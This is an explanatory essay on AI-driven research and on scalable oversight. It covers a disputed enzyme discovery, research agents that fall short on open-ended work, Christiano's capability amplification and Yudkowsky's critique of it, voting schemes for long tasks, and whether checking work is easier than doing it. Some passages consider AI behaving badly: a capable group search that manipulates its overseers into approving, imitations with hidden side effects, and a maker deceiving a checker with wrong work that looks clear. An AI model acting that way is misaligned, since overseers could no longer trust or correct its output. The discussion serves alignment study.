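In September 2026, Anthropic made a similar claim in biology, saying that Claude had taken the first steps of a discovery on its own. Its scientists had given Claude five known reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents then searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic suspected a new mechanism for gene editing.

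Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not yet published their findings, but they had shared drafts and key results with Claude while using it for writing and coding. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who had been discussing the system with Mestre for years. Shipman said that many in the field knew of it.

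Mestre suspects his material may have helped train later versions of Claude, but accepts that he cannot be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. According to the article, Anthropic claimed only the enzyme's link with the repeating pattern as new, and acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. Mestre says his team had noticed those repeats more than a year earlier.

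Whether Claude worked independently matters for scientific credit and for judging how well it reasons. But if Mestre is right that the two findings are essentially the same, people had already made this discovery, and Anthropic can claim only speed. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis. There is also less to verify than the announcement suggested, because nobody has established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes.

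OpenAI's "automated research intern" is another example of AI speeding up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By its own measurements, the company reached this goal in September 2026, when its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of their own.

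Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figures come from an automatic classifier and leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they cover research that is easier to judge. A one-line correction and a new plan for the experiment each count as an intervention, so the figures don't show how much help people gave. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

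### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when agents have to make those decisions themselves. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data that a prediction model is suited to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

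The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help only for problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The researchers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

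They nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could exist. Viet Nguyen, a co-author, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent still had 110 hours left but never changed course. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

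GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on the second question, but it used up its budget in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample, however, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI system had written the submissions. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra, the only system to solve anything in Epoch's official test.

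These agents failed at work that people had already done. The original researchers had spent months on their papers and the agents only days, but the agents left much of their budget unused, and more of the same work probably would not have fixed their poor choices of data. AI systems can therefore succeed in one field where experts failed, and fall short of ordinary good researchers in another.

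### Does success depend on automatic scoring?

One explanation for this uneven record is that AI systems succeed where a computer can score the result. A system can then discard bad attempts without asking a person, and developers can use the score as a reward in training. Searches guided by such scores produced the evolved circuit, the detector layouts and AlphaEvolve's programs. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score for whether a paper was worth publishing.

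The pattern exists partly because results that a computer can score are more likely to become known as successes. Anyone can confirm that a matrix method uses 48 multiplications, but an expert needs days to judge a research paper, and the dispute over the enzyme may never be settled.

Several results also did not depend on automatic scoring. The proof about unit distances first appeared in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean version came later. In the second round of First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty expert referees, rather than a computer, graded the answers, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The problems still had clear standards of correctness, so success seems to follow such standards more closely than it follows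 automatic scoring.

AI systems can also fail when their answers are scored automatically. Lean can check definitively whether any proof submitted to it is valid, yet Astra failed at 66 of the 68 problems in its official run. Part of the difficulty is that a proof checker can confirm individual steps but cannot measure whether they lead towards a solution. AlphaEvolve's scoring program is more helpful because it can rank imperfect programs, so the system can improve a little at a time.

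The rejected research papers complicate the explanation further, because other AI systems did review the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications to their claims. A better reviewer might have helped, but nobody knows how good these reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

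An explanation based on scoring also leaves out the choice of question. Bloom's 68 problems had already been stated, and people supplied even the two research questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems rather than to find them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed partly because they had to work out what else was worth asking once their first ideas hadn't worked.

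## Can many limited workers produce what none of them could?

No single employee of an aircraft manufacturer could design an airliner, but several thousand of them together can. If AI systems could work the same way, people might be able to build a capable process out of many workers, each limited enough for a person to check or trust, instead of relying on one system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Paul Christiano set out this idea in 2016 and called it capability amplification. It raises two separate questions: whether the group can do things its members cannot, and whether a group whose members all mean well will also act well.

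### Building a better answerer from a weaker one

Christiano begins with a policy, meaning any rule that determines what an agent does in response to what it observes. The policy, A, might be a person who thinks about each question for an hour, or a program that answers in a second. Amplifying A means building a better policy, A⁺, by using A many times along with any other available tools and human thought. A⁺ may need far more resources than A. If A takes one second to answer and A⁺ has a day, A⁺ can consult A 86,400 times in a row.

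Christiano's example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A cannot answer it directly because it has not put together the relevant facts, though it can supply all of them. The person running the process first asks how people measure solubility, and A replies that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks separately how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person compares the figures and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble.

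In this example a person chose the questions, but copies of A can also do this. In the simplest arrangement Christiano described, one copy of A writes a hint for another copy, which then answers. In a more elaborate one, a leading copy questions other copies, which can question further copies. In the most general one, the copies also share a memory and can run programs on its contents.

### How far repeated amplification can go

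Even if A⁺ is better than A, it can't be amplified in the same way, because it takes a day to answer and nobody can consult it thousands of times in a day. Christiano therefore requires each new starting point to be a policy that takes little compute to run, such as a small neural network. Someone has to find such a policy, B, that is no better than A⁺, amplify B to get B⁺, find another such policy, C, that is no better than B⁺, and so on. A policy is reachable from A if such a chain leads from A to it.

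The chain can even start from a policy that does nothing. Amplifying it once gives whatever a person can do alone in a day. Amplifying the result gives what a person can do in a day with help from many others who each had a day to work.

Some policies may stay out of reach no matter how often someone repeats the process. Christiano calls the barrier an obstruction. It divides the policies that take little compute to run into a weaker set and a stronger set. No policy in the weaker set, even after amplification, is as good as any policy in the stronger set, so repeating the process from a weaker policy never produces a stronger one.

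To find out where such barriers lie, Christiano considered what would happen if amplification never stopped. Each round adds another layer of helpers. If everyone asks ten questions, the sixth layer below the first person contains a million people. In the limit there is no bottom layer, and each person consults copies of the entire process. Christiano calls a very similar structure HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody could run this endless tree of people, but if it could not do a task, no number of rounds of amplification would be enough.

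### Tasks that may not divide

Christiano used an artificial example to prove that obstructions can exist. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible string of bits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read it to this person at one bit per second. If the process lasts a day, it cannot find the value for a string of 86,401 bits. Extra helpers make no difference, because nobody can infer the value for a longer string from the values for shorter ones.

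Limited workers could answer a different question about the same 86,401-bit string, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s. One worker could count the 1s in the first half, another could count those in the second half, and a third could combine their answers. The original question is hard to divide because it has no parts whose answers help with the whole, not because the string is long.

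Christiano did not think every obstruction of this kind would matter. If the values were arbitrary, another random set would do as well. If they stood for what a person would value after long reflection, he thought a capable system could manage for a while with simpler preferences, such as avoiding anything terrible and keeping people in control. He was more worried about information a system needs to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose out to one that had it.

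His other example, which is closer to real work, is writing a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each worker has one day, and none has encountered calculus before. The obvious plan requires at least one worker to understand the theory, but a day may be too short for that. If it is, the understanding has to be spread across many workers, who must together correctly explain something none of them understands. Christiano thought this sounded hard and did not offer a solution.

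The workers could leave notes, but each newcomer has to read them and do the work in a single day. Notes that taught all of calculus would use up the day before the newcomer had written anything. The plan can therefore work only if the workers can explain each idea so that others can use it without learning what it rests on. People often use ideas this way. A nurse, for example, can use a formula for a drug dose without being able to derive it. But someone who knows only the formula may not notice when it doesn't apply to a patient, and the author of a good textbook has to notice such limits constantly.

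### Training a model to imitate the process

In 2016 Christiano thought capability amplification was an unpromising subject for machine-learning researchers, but two years later he was testing it at OpenAI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described training a model to imitate the slow process, which produces the fast policy that each round needs. They called this iterated amplification.

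A human expert receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of an AI model answer these, and the expert combines their replies into a final answer. The model then trains on the original question and the final answer, so that it learns to produce in one step what the expert and several copies produced together. At first the model's replies are random and don't help the expert, but it soon learns to answer the simple questions that the expert can answer alone. The expert can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and it takes the expert's place for most of the training examples.

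If all goes well, the model approximates a huge team of experts while running as fast as an ordinary model. It may solve problems quite differently from the team, since it learns only from the team's answers, not from how the team divided the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns by imitation rather than by earning rewards.

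Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to compute where a given item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. To find where an item goes after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it goes after 8, then where an item in that position goes after another 8. In other puzzles, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network, or the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

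The model learned these puzzles almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Generating the training examples roughly doubled the computation for each question.

However, the questions were easy to split, and a short program, rather than a person, split them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results gave no evidence on whether people can divide up interesting real problems. They were still optimistic, because the model has something to learn as long as a person working with several copies of it does slightly better than one copy alone. For example, they suggested comparing two designs for a public transport system by asking separately about routes, building costs, maintenance and disruption, and dividing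 each of these questions further. But a small improvement in one round does not guarantee another in the next, and a point at which the improvements stop is called an obstruction.

### Could one-day workers invent advanced mathematics?

In 2018 MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, published a critique of Christiano's approach by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky asked how a group of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each worked for only one day, started with a knowledge of arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the evening.

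Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks. Training benefits from knowing how the slope of a network's error changes as each of its settings changes. The full table of these second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million settings. The method extracts useful information from this table without writing it out. Yudkowsky chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would let someone use the method in a design. Comparing a single second derivative to acceleration can explain it, but someone who does not know calculus could hardly use Hessian-free optimisation, let alone invent it.

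Yudkowsky accepted that the workers could succeed by carrying out an intelligent program one instruction at a time. Christiano's most general arrangement, with its shared memory and programs, would permit this. But the workers would then be acting as parts of a computer, without understanding the result. Yudkowsky asked how the group could reach the invention any other way.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He did not mean this exact example, since developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected amplification to do things he considered even harder, but was not sure what Yudkowsky would consider harder. AI systems have since developed new algorithms, such as AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices, but this does not answer Yudkowsky's question. AlphaEvolve's language model had already learned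 from a great deal of advanced mathematics, whereas the workers in Yudkowsky's example start with arithmetic.

Yudkowsky also argued that amplification needs some sign of whether it is improving, such as the result of a game. He imagined a Go program that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, but whose developers never train it on game results. They could train a second program to imitate the first one's longer runs, then run the second for longer still. The play would improve only up to the level that the original program could have reached with unlimited time. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not find this a strong objection, because he expected that people would eventually converge on good enough answers even if each had little time.

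Yudkowsky doubted that many limited workers could produce what none of them could alone. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. History cannot easily settle this disagreement. People did progress from counting to general relativity over many generations, but each contributor had years to learn what earlier ones had found.

### Experiments with programmers, film reviews and books

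Ought, a research organisation, tried dividing real problems among people who each had very little time. In its relay programming experiments, a programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then left code and notes for another programmer who had never seen the puzzle. The relays solved only a few of the puzzles they attempted. One likely reason is the time each programmer needed to catch up. Someone who spends eight minutes understanding the notes has only two left to make progress and write notes for the next person.

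Ought also tested whether people could divide up the checking of an argument, which it called factored evaluation. Judges decided whether claims about a film review were true without reading the whole review. People who had read it supplied arguments, and each judge assessed only a small step. The review was short enough for the researchers to check the verdicts against the full text, but this meant they could not learn from the experiment how well the method would work for material that nobody can read as a whole. Ought later moved from such experiments to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

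In 2021 OpenAI used decomposition to train versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, a task that takes people many hours. The books were too long for the model to read at once, so it summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, until a single summary of the book remained. Human judges could therefore give feedback on any one step by reading a few pages instead of a whole book.

The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which averaged more than 100,000 words. People who had read each book rated the summaries out of seven. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, roughly the quality of an average summary written by a person, and about 15% scored five. Many read like lists of events, as one would expect when each worker sees only one passage. A detail in chapter 2 that seems minor may explain the ending, but the worker summarising chapter 2 has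 no reason to keep it. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to divide up books to summarise them now, but the same problem would arise with any material too large for the best available model to read at once.

### Long chains of small steps

A book summary can still be useful with a few mistakes, but in many tasks a single wrong step spoils the result. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a worker gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Now suppose three workers do each step and the majority decides. A step then goes wrong only if at least two workers make a mistake, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of completing the whole task correctly rises to about 99.7%.

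The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent. Suppose a worker is always right on 999 of the steps and always wrong on the remaining one. Its average reliability is still 99.9%, but it will never complete the task, with or without voting. Voting favours a worker's most common answer, so it can even make results worse. If the worker gets the hard step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, three votes reduce the chance of getting that step right to about 35%, and eleven votes to about 25%.

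*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to write out a whole solution had usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

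Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. A call received only the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found these were often signs of confusion. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

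If a worker is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, simple majorities of three would complete a million steps only about 5% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three votes raises this to about 99.9%. The number of votes needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Giving each worker a longer run of moves would require far more votes, because two workers will seldom agree on every move in a long series.

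This experiment shows that a group can be far more reliable than its members, but not that it can be more inventive. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the workers only had to follow it. A person making one move per second could finish the puzzle in about twelve days, and a short computer program could finish it almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to study the execution of a plan separately from the insight needed to find one. Their results for agents that decide for themselves how to divide a problem are only preliminary and come from multiplying large numbers.

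The Towers of Hanoi also suits voting unusually well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes failures on long versions of the puzzle to an accumulation of small random errors, the kind voting removes. Even so, Meyerson and colleagues found that a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

### When workers repeat the same mistake

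In other puzzles, such moves are decisive. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces must swap places on a narrow board by sliding or jumping. They too gave the model the strategy and called it separately for each move. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces on each side it got some moves wrong more than half the time. Its typical error was to leave out one piece when copying a long row of identical pieces.

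Pushkin and Abbé then tried a system that first collects several independent answers from the model about the next move, and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, it prompts the model to predict eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards predictions that contradict the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. The table gives o4-mini's success rates with each method.

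| Method | 11 pieces a side (143 moves) | 12 pieces a side (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | 14% | 0% |
| One move at a time, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| Looking ahead, with voting | 100% | 56% |

Voting alone had been enough for a million moves of one puzzle, but it usually failed within 168 moves of another. Looking ahead helped because the model could sometimes get a difficult move right if it started earlier. On a longer version of the second puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves before. On the 168-move version, looking ahead used over four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as ordinary voting. It can also miss an error if the first answers all agree on it. On the longest versions, Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 answers per move to make such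 false agreement less likely.

Developers of voting systems do not always have evidence that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting as a way to make business software reliable, assumes that they are, and that the model is right more often than not. If the model usually gets a step wrong, the paper recommends dividing the step further or using a more capable model, but somebody has to find those steps first. Meyerson and colleagues could measure error rates in advance because they knew the correct move in every position. When nobody can check the work, a unanimous vote looks the same whether the workers are right or share a mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls agreement on a shared mistake "confabulation consensus" and gives shared training data as one of its causes.

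Using different models may help with puzzles, since Pushkin and Abbé found that each model they tested had trouble with mostly different moves. Three different models would then be less likely to fail on the same move than three copies of one model. But models trained on much the same human writing may still share mistaken assumptions that no puzzle would reveal.

### When it is worth dividing a task

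Most practical tasks have no known strategy, and the agents working on them have to share what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. Each team had the same tools and total computation as the single agent.

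The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different aspects of a company separately, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning, where each decision depends on the ones before it, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute such losses to communication, since a team has to compress its work into messages, whereas a single agent has a full record of what it has done.

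When agents worked separately and pooled their results without a coordinator, the team's errors were 17.2 times the single agent's, by the researchers' measure. When a coordinator checked the results before combining them, the team's errors were 4.4 times the single agent's. Such checking lets at least one worker see more than one piece of the problem, as looking ahead does in the checkers puzzle.

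These figures do not refute Christiano's idea, because he allowed the amplified process to use vastly more computation than its members. Kim and colleagues kept the total fixed, so they measured whether dividing a task is a good use of limited computation. A team that loses under those conditions might still win with a thousand times as much computation. But the results on planning suggest that extra workers help least on tasks that require a long chain of decisions, each dependent on earlier ones, as much original research does.

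### Does the group keep its members' good intentions?

A group of well-meaning workers may do harm even if it becomes capable. This is the first problem Yudkowsky raised in his critique. He compared the group to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that the person does not understand the conversation. Yudkowsky added that the person also has no influence over it, and could not use it to order the food they like.

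Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a group of people who each live for one day and pass on one another's phone numbers, with nobody knowing the overall plan. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that an agent's good intentions can affect only what the agent understands. If the bureaucracy used Hessian-free optimisation for something terrible, its kind and honest members would not object, because they would not know what Hessian-free optimisation was.

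Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, and said his argument had never assumed they do. He thought systems become misaligned because of particular optimisation pressures, when something in them searches for results and comes to pursue the wrong ones. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such harmful search, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat.

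Yudkowsky thought a large enough group might reintroduce the search by generating many candidate solutions and keeping those its members approved of most. If this search became much more capable than the members, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them into approving. Christiano agreed that this would put everyone "back to square one", and replied that amplification works only if the group can become more capable without such a search. Whether it can depends on how far thinking can be divided, which he hoped experiments on simple tasks would show.

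Training a model to imitate the group creates a further risk. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the original, and said this was why the approach interested him. But real imitations are inexact. One that behaved like a slightly less intelligent version of the person would probably be safe, but one that merely seemed human to its testers might differ in ways they hadn't detected, and its work might have hidden side effects. Exact imitation is also hard, because an imitator needs the original's abilities as well as its own. People are much more intelligent than pocket calculators, for instance, but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that any system able to imitate people closely enough would already be dangerously powerful, so its developers would need a way to align it before they could begin.

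Christiano accepted that exact imitation was implausible and did not plan to rely on it. He hoped the amplified group, being more capable than the model in training, could oversee that model with some access to its internal workings. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He thought most of the difficulties Yudkowsky listed were real, but that other approaches to alignment would face them too.

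Meyerson and colleagues see the workers' narrow view as an advantage. If each worker has one small, well-defined job, people can restrict its access and audit its work, and workers have little opportunity to conspire. Small models can also do most of the work, which avoids some of the dangers of more powerful ones. This is a good argument for narrow jobs when workers might have harmful aims, but a narrow view also prevents an honest worker from noticing that the plan itself is wrong.

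The Towers of Hanoi experiment illustrates this. The researchers gave every worker a strategy that is correct only for an even number of disks. If someone used it on 21 disks, the workers could make more than two million legal moves, exactly as instructed, and the tower would end up on the wrong peg. More votes would not help, because every worker would be doing its job correctly. To catch the error, someone would have to check the finished tower and know which peg it belonged on.

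## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Moving the tower took over two million moves, but anyone who knew the right peg could see at a glance that it had ended up on the wrong one. Many people think most work is like this, easier to check than to do. If they are right, people can safely delegate a great deal of work that they could never do themselves. The best-known support for this view comes from computer science.

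### Questions with short, checkable answers

Suppose someone has a list of 100 numbers, each thirty digits long, and wants to know whether any selection of them adds up to a given total. There are 2¹⁰⁰ selections, or about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a method that is quick for every such list. But if someone else proposes a selection that works, confirming it takes at most 99 additions.

In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to a class called NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check quickly. ("Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube.) The questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given such a proof form a class called P, which lies inside NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some questions in NP are not in P, which would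 mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

Anyone who can check work can always do it too, however slowly. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, one can propose candidates and test each until one passes, so how much harder doing is than checking depends on the amount of searching required.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people read too much into the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't apply to work that is hard to check. Even within NP, some problems are as easy to solve as to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as finding it.

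NP also does not guarantee a short proof when the answer is no. If no selection from the list adds up to the total, there may be no quick way to show it, because a proof has to rule out every selection. Delegators often want this kind of answer, such as that a program has no security holes. A comment on Wentworth's post gives the example of verifying that a plan contains no hidden message, which is not easy even for someone who can read the plan.

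### A program that halts

Wentworth's own counterexample comes from outside NP. Writing a program that eventually stops, or halts, is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. One can run a program and wait, but if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

Checking is harder than making in this example because the maker can choose any program that halts, while the checker has to deal with whatever program arrives. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about language. Stringing words together at random by the rules of grammar is easy but useless, and producing a sentence with a particular meaning can be as hard as analysing one. Having more correct answers makes it easier to produce one, but not necessarily to check one.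 *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to describe. When a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check other answers by comparing them with it.

Another objection is that the maker can supply a proof along with the program, for instance by pointing out that the program's only loop counts down from ten and stops at zero. If the proof is too hard to follow, the checker can send both back. Another comment on the post suggests an example where this clearly helps. To produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes, the maker can pick two 300-digit primes and multiply them. Someone who sees only the 600-digit result has no practical way to confirm that it is such a product, but anyone who also receives the two primes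 can check the claim on a computer in moments.

Christiano thought the halting example was no more worrying than a similar one about a pile of sand. Someone who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can make it twelve inches tall, but checking that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take very precise instruments. The person checking can instead ask for a taller pile, or for a simpler program if the one they receive is baffling.

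A reply to Christiano pointed out that the right to send work back helps only if doubtful cases look doubtful. A maker who wants to deceive the checker will look for a program that seems certain to halt but does not. The right therefore protects a delegator from confusing work, but not from wrong work that looks clear.

### Experience in research and development

Christiano relies more on experience of ordinary work than on the theory of computation. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Testing whether a computer chip is good is much easier than building a good one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. He thinks the same is true of software, if the person checking it can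 run it and its author explains it and writes good tests. He also thinks so of fuzzier subjects such as philosophy, though he admits that the evidence there is less objective.

Christiano was responding to Yudkowsky, who argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that there is no decisive AI output that people could check first and then safely use. (The list was last updated in 2025, and Christiano answered an earlier version.) A decisive output is a plan or design that people could use to end the danger from AI altogether. Such a plan would be valuable because the system that made it knew things about the world that people did not, so people could not use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. If they could, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky compares their position to that of someone in the thirteenth century who studies the design of an air conditioner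 and cannot see why the air comes out cold.

Christiano called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because it does not fit his view of research and development. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on one decisive output. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advances in alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risks. He added that easy checking was not central to his hopes for alignment.

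The air conditioner also helps explain why experience seems to favour Christiano. The thirteenth-century reader could not have followed the design, but would have felt the cold air from a working machine. Most research and development produces something that people can try, and Christiano writes that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing the failures. He accepts that some of the most important questions about alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead. Experience with chips is weaker evidence about these questions, or about any plan that people have to judge before trying it.

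Everyday experience may also mislead because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check, as the reply to Christiano pointed out, so the examples that come to mind are not typical of all work. Checking is not always easier for AI models either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions one test in which a model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, and another study that found models were better at producing work than at verifying it.

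### Flaws that buyers do not notice

Wentworth thinks that most purchases are examples of failed checking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks round his house at his keyboard, water bottle, carpet, refrigerator and other purchases. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and he would gladly have paid to avoid. He did not notice these flaws when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them.

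One of his examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which he and Christiano have debated at length. It blows hot air out the window, and warm air leaks into the house to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels a cold breeze, and may never learn how much the leaking air reduces the cooling.

Contracted software has the same problem. If Wentworth pays someone to write part of an app, he wants to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification could in principle settle both, but he thinks expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. Even then, he expects a security expert would distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

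One commenter reported the opposite experience, having mostly found good features they had not known about in popular products. Investigating a random sample of products could settle this, but it would be expensive. Other defenders of Christiano's view say that a refrigerator with hidden flaws is a counterexample only if building a better one would be easier than finding the flaws, and that for almost everyone building one would be much harder.

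This defence is correct, but it shows how weak the claim is. If finding a refrigerator's flaws takes a week and building one takes ten years, checking is over 500 times easier than doing, yet hardly any buyer will spend the week. A delegator needs checking to be easy enough to actually do, which is a stronger condition than being easier than the work.

AI makes this difference more important because it reduces the cost of producing work faster than the cost of checking it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured both costs by having AI models write misinformation and AI agents fact-check it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an article cost 1.38 US cents to write and 17.89 cents to check, about 13 times as much. For the cheapest models, the ratio was over 100. The comparison favors writing, because the models could make things up, whereas an accurate article would also have needed research. But a reader who does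 not know which articles are accurate has to pay for the checking either way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when checking depends on scarce experts and slow feedback, competition will push people to use AI work without checking it.

### All the properties that matter, or only some

Wei writes that it takes a team of engineers years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A layperson can see that photographs load and comments appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will handle ten times as many users.

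Christiano and Wentworth could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether people can check all the properties that matter, or only some of them. Wentworth needs to show only that there is some property people can't check and without which the work is useless or dangerous. He describes a product that the company can launch only once, and that works only if each of a hundred workers does their part correctly. If it fails, a worker may not be able to tell even then whether their own part was at fault.

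The reply to Christiano argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation. This is a good answer if the delegator can absorb some losses, or if the chance of punishment deters cheating. It is less convincing when one missed flaw could cause irreversible harm.

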